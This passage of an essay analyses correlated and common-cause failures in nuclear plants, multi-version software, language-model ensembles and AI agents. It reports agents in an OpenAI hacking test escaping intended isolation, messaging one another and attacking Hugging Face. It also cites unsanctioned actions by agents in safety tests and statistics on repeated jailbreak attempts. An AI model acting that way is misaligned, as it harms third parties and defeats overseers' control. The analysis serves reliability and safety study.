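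The counts also depend on how failure is defined. According to Wishart and colleagues, 53 of the 164 common-cause events in 2006–2020 (1997–2001 also had 164) involved instruments that had drifted outside their permitted settings. They suspect many of these instruments would still have worked, and want to drop such events from the data.

Their most important objection is about extreme environmental stress, such as debris that chokes a plant's water intake. When this causes a failure in a group of two parts, it disables both about 22% of the time, more than ten times the generic figure. A storm that clogs the intake can also cause the emergency itself, but the usual models treat the failure as a random event that can follow any emergency. Wishart and colleagues therefore want risk models to treat the lost pumps as a consequence of the storm. They are right, provided that someone adds the storms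 to the model. Deleting the events from the common-cause data without doing so would understate the plants' risk.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The three operating reactors shut down, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators, at reactor 6, kept supplying power. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 lost their cooling, and their cores melted.

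Most of the generators needed seawater for cooling, but some used air. Two of the air-cooled ones, which served reactors 2 and 4, stood above the floodwater and could still have run, but the switchgear that distributed their power was in a basement and flooded. Air cooling had removed their dependence on seawater, but a flood could still disable them through their switchgear. The generator that kept working was also air-cooled, but its switchgear stayed dry, and it helped to keep reactors 5 and 6 safe.

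The monthly tests measured how often a generator failed to start on an ordinary day, so they could not have revealed the risk, however many the generators passed. The plant needed its generators because an earthquake had cut the power lines, and the same earthquake had caused the tsunami. The chance of losing all the generators, given that the plant needed them, was therefore far higher than the test record suggested.

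The flood also crossed from one reactor to the next. Standard common-cause figures don't cover failures across reactors, because the NRC's database collects events one reactor at a time. An NRC report lists such failures as an area where the guidance needs revision. Ma and colleagues report a concern that applying the same figures across a whole site would overstate the risk, since equipment at different reactors usually has weaker links. That concern may be fair for a maintenance error, but in a flood the equipment that can fail together includes everything below the waterline, whichever reactor it serves.

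### Backups and repeated rounds

Linked failures make a backup less reliable, but not a chain in which every step has to succeed, as the example of the paired AI agents showed. A series of repeated rounds is such a chain. For three car trips, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, a β of 1% lowers the chance of at least one failure from 0.300% to 0.298%.

Many safety systems combine redundancy with repeated risk, because they call on the same backups again and again. Suppose that a plant needs its three backups 10,000 times and that crews repair any fault before the next occasion. If the backups are independent, the chance that all three ever fail together is 0.001%. With β at 1%, it is 9.5%. Most of the error in the first figure comes from multiplying the backups' failure rates, and very little comes from compounding the risk over 10,000 occasions.

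In the running example, a β of 1% means that 1% of each round's failure probability comes from a shared cause that makes every round fail. The chance of at least one failure falls from 63.2% to 62.8%, a difference no operator would notice. The chance of ten or more failures rises from about 1 in 9 million to about 1 in 900,000. In nine out of ten of those cases, all 10,000 rounds fail.

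## Shared weaknesses in separately built programs and AI models

Running a second copy of a program doesn't protect against bugs, because both copies have the same bugs and fail on the same inputs. Computer scientists therefore proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write N programs from the same specification, every program runs on each input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each of three programs fails on one input in 10,000 and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input only about 3 times in 100 million.

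### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Airbus was already using two such programs to control the flaps and slats of its A310 airliner.

Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the specification of a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven students each wrote a program without discussing it with the others, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

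Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected, and eight failed together on two inputs.

The students' backgrounds don't explain this well. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others. For example, some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

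Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of any problem might be harder than others. They also suggested that debugging might remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, testing makes each program more reliable but the remaining failures more alike.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misstating what had been done. Knight and Leveson had tested versions of only one small program, and they did not claim that N-version programming was useless. Their counts imply that if three of the versions are picked at random, at least two fail together on an average of 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single version. Voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of 19, but the factor would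 have been more than 600 if the versions had failed independently.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical explanation in 1985, which Ghanem (2026) restates in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen one fails on input x. Two programs built independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that the system will meet gives

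P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability of joint failure if the programs fail independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it makes joint failures more common, even if the teams share nothing except the problem.

In the icy city, 1 trip in 100 is icy. Suppose a randomly chosen driving program fails on 1 icy trip in 100 and never on a dry one. Two separately built programs would then both fail on 1 trip in a million, which is 100 times as often as independence predicts.

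Knight and Leveson's programs also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, by a smaller but still large factor. The average pair failed together on 13 inputs in a million, compared with about 0.4 in a million under independence. When one program failed, any given other program failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, which would be a β of 1.8% in the beta-factor model.

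Some inputs are harder than others, which matters here because both programs face the same input, so a hard one makes both more likely to fail. The formula for independent risks still holds for a single car whose icy trips occur at random.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

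P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

A covariance can be negative. If one driving program fails only on ice and the other only in fog, and the two conditions never occur together, the programs never fail on the same trip, whereas independent programs sometimes would. Mixing methods is never worse than the average of using each method twice, because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, but it can be worse than using the better method twice.

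Ghanem applies the same algebra to an AI model that writes code and another that checks it. A flaw escapes when the first model makes it and the second misses it, so more flaws escape when both models are weak on the same code. He proposes comparing how often the checker misses flaws the writer made with how often it misses flaws planted independently. A checker from another company may do no better if both models were trained on the same public code.

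### AI coding agents on the same task

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests.

| | Students' programs | AI agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
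| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program in a million tests | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |
| Average failures with three-way voting | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but voting helped them less. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 agent programs all failing on the same 419 inputs. Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. A majority vote among three programs would fail on all 419 inputs if at least two of them were among those 18.

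Programs written in all three languages and by models from several companies made the mistake. When both programs in a pair had some failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 55% of pairs from different agent systems and 65% of pairs from the same system, so switching systems helped only a little.

Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy. However, the averages overstate the benefit, because one program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average would be about 173 failures for a single program and 123 with voting. A single program picked at random had a 56% chance of never failing, and a random trio had a 68% chance. Voting therefore helped, but not enough to justify multiplying failure rates as if the programs failed independently.

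Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can show that separately built programs fail independently at the failure rates life-critical software needs. They also argue that the other arguments for independence are too weak to replace an experiment.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Many systems now combine AI models by letting them vote, check one another or take different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the models' mistakes are in two public collections of multiple-choice results. In Stanford's collection of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. In Hugging Face's collection of 349 models, the figures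 were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often than others. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

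These figures measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so we can't use them directly in a reliability calculation. A wrong option may also tempt anyone who half understands the question, which would make random choice too low a baseline. Mistakes in the answer key can also make two good models seem to share more errors, because both are marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. If 3% of the questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, they make up about a tenth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 70%, but half the apparent errors of a model that scores 94%.

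Still, shared errors have practical effects. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. They also simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each using a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the models' agreement was error.

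### When every model is wrong

If every model gets a question wrong, neither a vote among them nor a program that picks the best model for each question can produce the right answer. The share of such questions is the *all-wrong rate*. Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a preprint from the company KAIKAKU, measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including several leading models of mid-2026. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%. The best single model scored 83.6%, and even a perfect method of choosing among the models could not have scored more than 94.8%.

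Chen compared this with a prediction based on the correlations between pairs of models. In the prediction, each model has a hidden score on each question, drawn from a bell curve, and answers wrongly if the score is too low. After matching the scores to how often each pair of models failed together, Chen predicted that all the models would be wrong on about 2.3% of questions, less than half the real rate.

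No calculation from pairs alone can fix the all-wrong rate, as three models are enough to show. Suppose that each is wrong half the time, and consider three possibilities:

- All three models fail independently. They are all wrong on 1/8 of the questions.
- On a quarter of the questions nobody is wrong, and on the rest exactly two models are wrong, with each pair equally likely. All three are never wrong together.
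- On a quarter of the questions all three are wrong, and on the rest exactly one is, with each model equally likely.

In every case, any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions. The pairwise figures alone therefore can't show whether all the models are wrong together on none of the questions, an eighth of them or a quarter.

The problem grows with the number of models. Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of questions, and each is independently wrong on 20% of the rest. Two models are both wrong on 8.8% of questions. With ten models, all are wrong on 5.0%, and adding more can't bring the rate below 5%. Under the bell-curve model, the predicted rate keeps falling towards zero as models are added, unless the scores are perfectly correlated. Chen found that the prediction matched the data for two models but was about 2.5 times too low for all 67.

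That factor is uncertain because the all-wrong rate is based on only 17 questions, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A rate of 2.3% would have produced seven or eight such questions. The excess would therefore disappear if about nine of the 17 had a faulty answer key, or correct answers in a form that the automatic grader didn't recognise. Chen also reports that an earlier version of the analysis used an unsuitable measure of correlation and put the factor at 32.

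How often every model is wrong also depends on the form of the question. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. But 52 models guessing independently among four options would all miss a question only about once in 3 million times, so multiple choice can hide questions that no model can answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions, every model failed on 10 of them. That figure is less certain because a panel of AI models graded the answers, and graders can share the errors of the models they grade. Chen also found that every model failed on five of 63 programming problems, but that test had only 18 models.

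### Many answers to the same question

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to Fermi questions from 15 small and medium-sized models and measured each error in powers of ten. Fermi questions ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The answers are numbers, so averaging them can cancel out errors.

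The study split each error into the model's average error on that question and the individual answer's deviation from that average. After adjusting for changes of prompt between runs, the deviations of two copies of a model were almost uncorrelated, much as Eckhardt and Lee assume for separate programs given the same input. But the average error differed so much between questions that it accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variance. Across all questions, the errors of two copies of the same model therefore had a correlation of about 0.91.

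Both findings are correct, and which one matters depends on the decision. If one copy of a model gives an answer to a new question that is far too high, the other copies' answers probably are too. One copy's answer is therefore evidence about the others', except to someone who already knows how the model tends to err on that question.

Averaging N answers removes most of the individual deviation but none of the shared error, which is equivalent to having

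N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent answers, where ρ is the correlation. With ρ at 0.906, thirty copies are worth 1.1. Teams of thirty reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and right on average for each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

Letting the agents discuss their answers didn't help much either. After three rounds, the typical spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, while the shared error was practically unchanged. An observer might well have taken this convergence as a sign that the agents were right.

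Faults in the questions explain only a small part of the shared error. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, and removing those questions barely changed the results. But Fortuna and Bertalanič tested no leading models and gave those they did test little room to reason, so the 90.6% figure may not hold for the systems companies now use for difficult work.

### How much diversity helps

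Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59 on the Fermi questions, so thirty different models of similar quality would be worth about 1.65 independent answers. Combining the five models closest in accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each one. But none of the 4,928 combinations that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. This is consistent with Littlewood and Miller's result, which compares a mixture with the average of its components, because the best component can be better than the average.

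Chen found the same difficulty with majority votes. On a hard multiple-choice benchmark, a vote among three models scored 10 percentage points below the best of the three on average, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When the models were of similar quality, combining three different models beat combining three answers from the best model by about 2.7 points. On mathematics, the gain was 2 points, which could have been due to chance.

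Companies that want different models to check one another need to know which differences make shared errors less likely. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the text of 38 models by testing how much better a compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately. They also measured how often the same models gave the same wrong answers on ten other benchmarks. Agreement on errors beyond chance was about half as high in the most different fifth of pairs as in the most similar fifth. Pairs with more similar text shared more errors on all ten benchmarks, but the relation was clear on only four of them individually. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted almost none of the agreement on errors. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models by the compression measure makes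 a system more reliable.

### Copies that act and communicate

Copies of one model acting as agents have the same weaknesses and may also influence one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

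The messages are better evidence that the agents depended on one another than the count of 700, because they gave each agent a way to learn what the others were doing. The count alone doesn't show dependence, since agents that each joined independently with a probability of 58% would usually have produced a total within about 35 of 700. If tests of a single agent had found that it joined such an attack once in 1,000 times, independence would have predicted about one attacker among the 1,200.

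Whether this was one failure or 700 depends on what we count as a round. If each agent is a round, 700 of 1,200 rounds failed, but we can't put 58% into the formula as though the next 1,200 agents would act separately. If the whole test is one round, there was one failure, which tells us little about the rate until we know how many similar tests ran without an attack. Counting the whole test as one round is better for estimating the chance of another incident, and the number of agents involved then measures how bad an incident can be.

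The choice of whether to assume independence also matters when one agent acts many times. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If the actions had been spread independently across the runs, they would have affected about 18 runs, and the chance of their affecting 10 or fewer would have been about 1 in 18 million.

If the 19 unsanctioned actions were independent, about 14.5% of runs would be expected to contain at least one, but only 8.2% did. Assuming that runs are independent of each other, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action in ten further runs would be 57% at the observed rate, compared with 79% at the predicted rate.

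We can't tell from the counts why the actions clustered. An agent that has broken one rule may be more likely to break another, or some runs may have offered more opportunities from the start. The result also depends on how we divide an agent's behaviour into actions, since a single attempt recorded as three actions would produce a cluster by itself. Counting runs avoids this problem, but it treats a run with one unsanctioned action the same as a run with five.

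Communication between agents can make an incident much larger without making it more likely. If each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an attack, the chance that at least one does is 11.3%, and the expected number of attackers is 0.12. If the agents can communicate, and any attack that starts grows to 700 attackers, the chance of an attack is still 11.3%, but the expected number of attackers is 79. Tests of isolated agents would give the right chance of a first attack but understate the average number of attackers by a factor of about 660.

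## Unknown or unequal failure rates and heavy-tailed counts

An unknown failure rate makes the rounds dependent, as the example of nuclear war showed, because each result is evidence about the rate. Suppose a taxi company buys a driving program that is either perfectly safe or has a bug that makes it fail at random on 1 trip in 1,000. The company puts the chance of the bug at 10%, so the average failure rate is 1 in 10,000, as in the running example. For 10,000 trips, the formula gives a 63.2% chance of at least one failure. The correct figure is 10.0%, because the program will almost certainly fail if it has the bug and never fail otherwise. The expected number of failures is still 1, because there is a 10% chance of a bug that would cause about ten.

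After one failure, the company knows the program has the bug, and the chance that the next trip fails rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 trips without a failure, the chance of the bug drops from 10% to 3.9%, and after 10,000 it is about 1 in 200,000. An engineer who already knows whether the program has the bug can treat the trips as independent.

### Exchangeable rounds

Someone who doesn't know the failure rate may still think that the order of the rounds makes no difference. Rounds are *exchangeable* if the probability of a record depends only on how many rounds failed, not on which ones. In the 1930s, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite sequence of exchangeable rounds is a mixture of sequences of independent rounds. It behaves as if someone had first drawn a failure rate θ from some distribution, and each round had then failed independently with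 probability θ.

Two exchangeable rounds in an endless sequence therefore can't be negatively correlated. Their correlation is the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average of θ. In the taxi example the correlation is about 0.0009, which is enough to make the variance of the failure count ten times what it would be if the rounds were independent.

The theorem can fail for a finite sequence. The overflowing counter causes exactly one failure in a run of 10,000 rounds. The rounds within that run are exchangeable, but no mixture of rates guarantees exactly one failure. Over a longer run the order matters, because the failures come exactly 10,000 rounds apart. Order also matters when conditions change over time, as in a week of frost.

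### Jensen's inequality

When the rate is unknown, the chance of no failure in T rounds is the average of (1 − θ)^T over the possible values of θ. The curve (1 − x)^T is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points never runs below it. For such curves, Jensen's inequality gives

average of (1 − θ)^T ≥ (1 − p)^T.

If p is the correct average, uncertainty about the rate therefore lowers the chance of at least one failure below the formula's figure when there are two or more rounds, and makes no difference when there is only one.

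Suppose all rounds in a run have the same failure rate, which is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 10,000. The chance of at least one failure in 10,000 rounds is then 43.2%. In an earlier example with the same two rates, the chance was still 63.2% because every run contained 5,000 safe rounds and 5,000 risky ones. Here, each run is equally likely to contain 10,000 risky rounds or none.

For the same reason, it matters whether the cars in a fleet share one unknown failure rate or each have their own. Suppose 1,000 cars make 10,000 trips each. If each car independently has a 10% chance of a manufacturing fault that makes it fail on 1 trip in 1,000, about 100 cars will fail, and at least one almost certainly will. If instead all the cars run the same program, which has a 10% chance of containing a bug that causes the same failure rate, there is a 90% chance that no car fails and a 10% chance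 that almost every car does.

Jensen's inequality is reassuring only if p is the average rate, and people may use their best guess instead. The taxi company's best guess is that the program is perfectly safe, and at a rate of zero the formula gives no risk. An average has to include the rates we think are unlikely, and if those rates are high, they may account for nearly all of the average.

### Why survival can fall as a power of T

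A program usually has more than two possible failure rates. A common choice for an unknown probability is the *beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1),

and whose average is a/(a + b). With a = 0.1 and b = 1,000, the average is almost exactly 1 in 10,000, but the rates are very unequal. Half are below about 1 in 1.7 million, and only about 17% are above the average.

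The chance of no failure in T rounds is

Γ(a + b) Γ(b + T) ÷ [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + T)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When b is large, this is very nearly [b/(b + T)]^a. After a million rounds it is (1/1,001)^0.1, or about 50%. The formula for independent rounds gives e^(−100), which is less than 1 in 10^43.

The table gives the chance of at least one failure. All three columns have the same average rate.

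| Rounds | Rate known to be 1 in 10,000 | 10% chance of a bug | Beta-distributed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 10.0% | 49.9% |

The columns barely differ after 100 rounds, because even a system with one of the higher rates will probably not have failed yet, but they differ greatly in later rounds.

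To see why survival falls so slowly, consider a system with a clean record of t rounds. The chance that it fails in the next round is

λ_(t+1) = a ÷ (a + b + t).

The estimated chance of failure in the next round starts at 1 in 10,000, drops to 1 in 110,000 after 10,000 clean rounds and reaches 1 in 10 million after a million. It drops because the clean rounds are evidence that the system was one of the safer ones from the start, not because the system has changed.

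With a constant known failure rate, each round removes the same fraction of the surviving systems, so survival falls exponentially. With the beta distribution, the failure rate among the survivors eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. Each doubling of T then removes about 7% of the survivors, so survival falls in proportion to T^(−0.1). Survival reaches 50% after a million rounds and 25% after about a billion.

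The exponent depends on the distribution of rates near zero. Systems that survive T rounds mostly have rates below about 1/T, and for the beta distribution the share of systems with rates that low is proportional to T^(−a). Other mixtures give different curves, such as the taxi example, where survival levels off at 90% because a perfectly safe program never fails. If every program had a rate of at least 1 in a million, survival would eventually fall exponentially, but this might take millions of rounds to notice, and a short test cannot measure rates that low.

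### Repeated attacks on language models

AI researchers have found the same mathematics in experiments where they give a language model many attempts at each problem, or attack it many times with each forbidden request. Here, each attempt is a round, and an attack that gets the model to comply, called a *jailbreak*, is a failure of the model's safeguards.

Earlier studies had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate often falls as a power of k, the number of attempts. Once most attacks have succeeded, this quantity nearly equals the share of requests for which every attempt has failed. The result looked odd because, if the attempts on a request are independent, the chance that they all fail falls exponentially with k.

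Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that both findings can be true. For each of 128 mathematical problems and 159 harmful requests, they found the exponential fall expected if attempts are independent. The power law appeared only when they averaged over problems or requests with unequal success rates.

They also proved which distributions of rates have this effect. If the density of the single-attempt rate θ is approximately Cθ^(b−1) near zero, then for large k the share of requests that never succeed is approximately

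C Γ(b) k^(−b).

The converse also holds under mild conditions, so a power law with exponent b requires a density of this shape. The beta distribution has such a density, with b equal to its first parameter, a. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, b is 1 and the share is exactly 1/(k + 1).

The rates that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated mostly had the required shape, both for a family of small models called Pythia on the mathematics and for versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini on the harmful requests. The exception was a small version of Meta's Llama 3, whose resistance fell faster than any power law. It complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the fall. Because the explanation also accounts for this exception, the result supports it more strongly than another good fit would have.

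The evidence is weaker for very large numbers of attempts. If researchers try a request 10,000 times, they can't measure a success rate far below 1 in 10,000, yet rates that low determine how results change with further attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated them by fitting a smooth distribution. If some requests could never succeed, the share that had succeeded at least once would level off below 100% as attempts increased.

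There is also no general reason to expect a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that it appears partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. When a power law does hold, their method is useful for forecasting. In simulations, estimating the exponent from the distribution of single-attempt rates gave about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve.

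### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

In survival analysis, the *hazard rate* is the failure rate among the systems that have survived so far. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits Proschan (1963) with introducing the idea that a mixture of populations, each with its own constant hazard, has a falling hazard overall.

This matters for Ord's idea, which he has since withdrawn, that AI agents fail at a constant rate on long tasks. He checked it against METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes. If its failure rate were constant, it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks. METR estimated that it reached 80% on 15-minute tasks, and Ord reasonably treated the difference as noise.

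A constant hazard fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord noted that averaging over people of different abilities could explain this.

The analysis that changed Ord's mind used a *Weibull curve*, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

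e^(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale. The hazard falls with time if k is below 1, is constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. According to Ord, the estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The difference is large for anyone who needs high reliability. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task, a constant hazard implies 99% success on tasks of about 52 seconds, but with k at 0.6 the figure is about 3 seconds. METR's own type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that it puts the 99% point about 20 times as high. He concludes that this point is deeply uncertain.

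In the preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that curves of this kind can't show that the hazard falls within tasks. In one simulation, each task had a constant hazard, but some tasks were harder than others. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a k of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that convinced Ord. Zhao also proved that a Weibull k below 1 is consistent with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

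One post, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, suggests another interpretation, in which a task's length acts like an opponent's strength in chess. An agent of strength h would then complete a task of length t with probability h/(h + t), with no hazard building up during the task. But a constant hazard within each task gives exactly the same curve if the rates follow an exponential distribution across tasks, so more data on single runs would not distinguish the two explanations.

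Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes as a task goes on. If each task has a constant hazard, completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a two-hour task once, whatever the mixture of hazards. If the hazard falls during a task, the two one-hour runs are riskier than the single two-hour run, because the agent must get through the more dangerous early part twice. If the hazard rises, the two one-hour runs are safer.

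METR's data contain many repeated runs. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that an agent's runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. So some tasks are much harder for an agent than others of the same length. Zhao also cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which one run has a 50% chance of success was about 2.3 times the length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. With a constant hazard in each task, the ratio would be four.

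Both results suggest that hazards don't decline within tasks, and Zhao's main analysis found no evidence that they do. In METR's older data, the estimated hazard rose for all five leading models. It also rose for all five when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which matters because runs launched together may share a fault that makes them agree. In the newer data, the estimated hazard rose for three of the five leading models for which this comparison was possible. But when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had measured people's times rather than estimated them, none of the ten leading models clearly had a rising hazard.

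I would not read this as proof that agents get worse during a task.

The method assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, but no task in METR's data comes in several lengths. A two-day task may be more than twice as hard for an agent as a one-day task. Separating the explanations would require running agents repeatedly on the same task and stopping them at different points.

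### When failure counts are heavy-tailed

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. Strictly, this definition concerns arbitrarily large values, so it can't apply to a failure count, which never exceeds T. The practical question is whether the chance of n failures falls more slowly than exponentially over a wide range of n below T.

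Overdispersion alone doesn't make a count heavy-tailed. In the taxi example, the variance is ten times that of independent rounds, but the count stays close to zero or ten, and the chance of 30 or more failures is about 1 in 40 million. The beta distribution makes the variance 11 times as large, but the probabilities of large counts still fall exponentially, with each count about 9% less likely than the one before.

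In the beta example, the wait for the first failure has a heavy tail. So many systems have failure rates near zero that the average wait is infinite. Schaeffer and colleagues call their distributions of rates heavy-tailed in this sense, because many of the rates are near zero. Such rates lead to long waits but not to large numbers of failures.

Waits can also have heavy tails without following a power law. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied how many times in a row scientists failed to win grants, entrepreneurs failed to sell their companies or take them public, and terrorist groups failed to kill anyone. The streaks were longer than a constant chance of success predicts, but they followed a Weibull curve, which eventually falls faster than any power law. Unequal chances of success would also lengthen the streaks,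 but they can't be the whole explanation, because the last failed attempt in a streak was better on average than the first. For the companies, this difference could have been due to chance.

For the count itself to follow a power law, high rates have to be common enough. Suppose the chance that the rate exceeds x is

(x_0/x)^1.5

for every x between x_0 = 1/30,000 and 1. The average rate is again about 1 in 10,000. The table compares this mixture with the earlier ones over 10,000 rounds.

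| Failure rate | At least 1 failure | At least 10 | At least 100 | At least 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 63.2% | 1 in 9 million | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 10% chance of a bug | 10.0% | 5.4% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Beta distribution | 21.3% | 2.8% | 1 in a million | practically 0 |
| Power law | 48% | 0.7% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 160,000 |

Ten or more failures are less likely under the power law than under the beta distribution, but only the power law gives a real chance of a thousand or more. Long-run survival depends on the lowest rates in the mixture, not on the high rates that produce huge numbers of failures. No rate in the power-law mixture is below 1 in 30,000, so the chance of a million rounds without a failure is less than 1 in 100 trillion, compared with 50% under the beta distribution.

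Losses can be heavy-tailed even when counts are not, because a single failure can cause an extremely large loss. Perrier models AI risk by adding a small probability of a loss drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. This is a sensible way to test a company's plans, but the model assumes the heavy tail, so its results can't be evidence that losses from AI failures are heavy-tailed.

Cascades can also produce a power law, even when the rate at which they start is known. Suppose each failure, including those triggered by others, triggers r further failures on average. If r is 0.9, a cascade contains ten failures on average, and the chance that it reaches 1,000 is about 1 in 100,000. If r is 1, that chance is about 1 in 40, and it falls only by a factor of about three for each tenfold increase in size, until the limit on the number of rounds stops cascades from growing larger. When r is below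 1, the chance of very large cascades eventually falls exponentially with size, so a power law over a wide range requires r to be very close to 1.

Because cascades add failures, when r is 0.9 the average failure rate stays at 1 in 10,000 only if cascades start in 1 round in 100,000. The chance of at least one failure in 10,000 rounds is then 9.5%.

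## Distribution shift and errors that cluster in time

A failure rate can also change because the surroundings change, even if the system is as good as before. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which people trained or tested a system and those in which it runs. The self-driving car in the icy city has the same weakness in July, but its errors cluster when frost covers every road on the same morning.

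Suppose a system runs for 1,000 rounds a day. On 1 day in 100, at random, conditions are bad and each round fails with probability 1%. On all other days nothing fails. The average failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so the expected number of failures over ten days is 1, as in the running example. But failures happen only on bad days, and a bad day almost always causes at least one. The chance of at least one failure in ten days is therefore about

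1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%,

compared with 63.2% from the formula. A bad day brings about ten failures, and the chance of ten or more in ten days is about 5.4%, compared with 1 in 9 million for independent rounds.

The result depends on how long conditions last. The table keeps everything else the same, including that 1 spell in 100 is bad.

| Length of each spell | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 rounds | Average failures in a spell that has any |
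|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 63.2% | 1 |
| 10 rounds | 61.6% | 1.05 |
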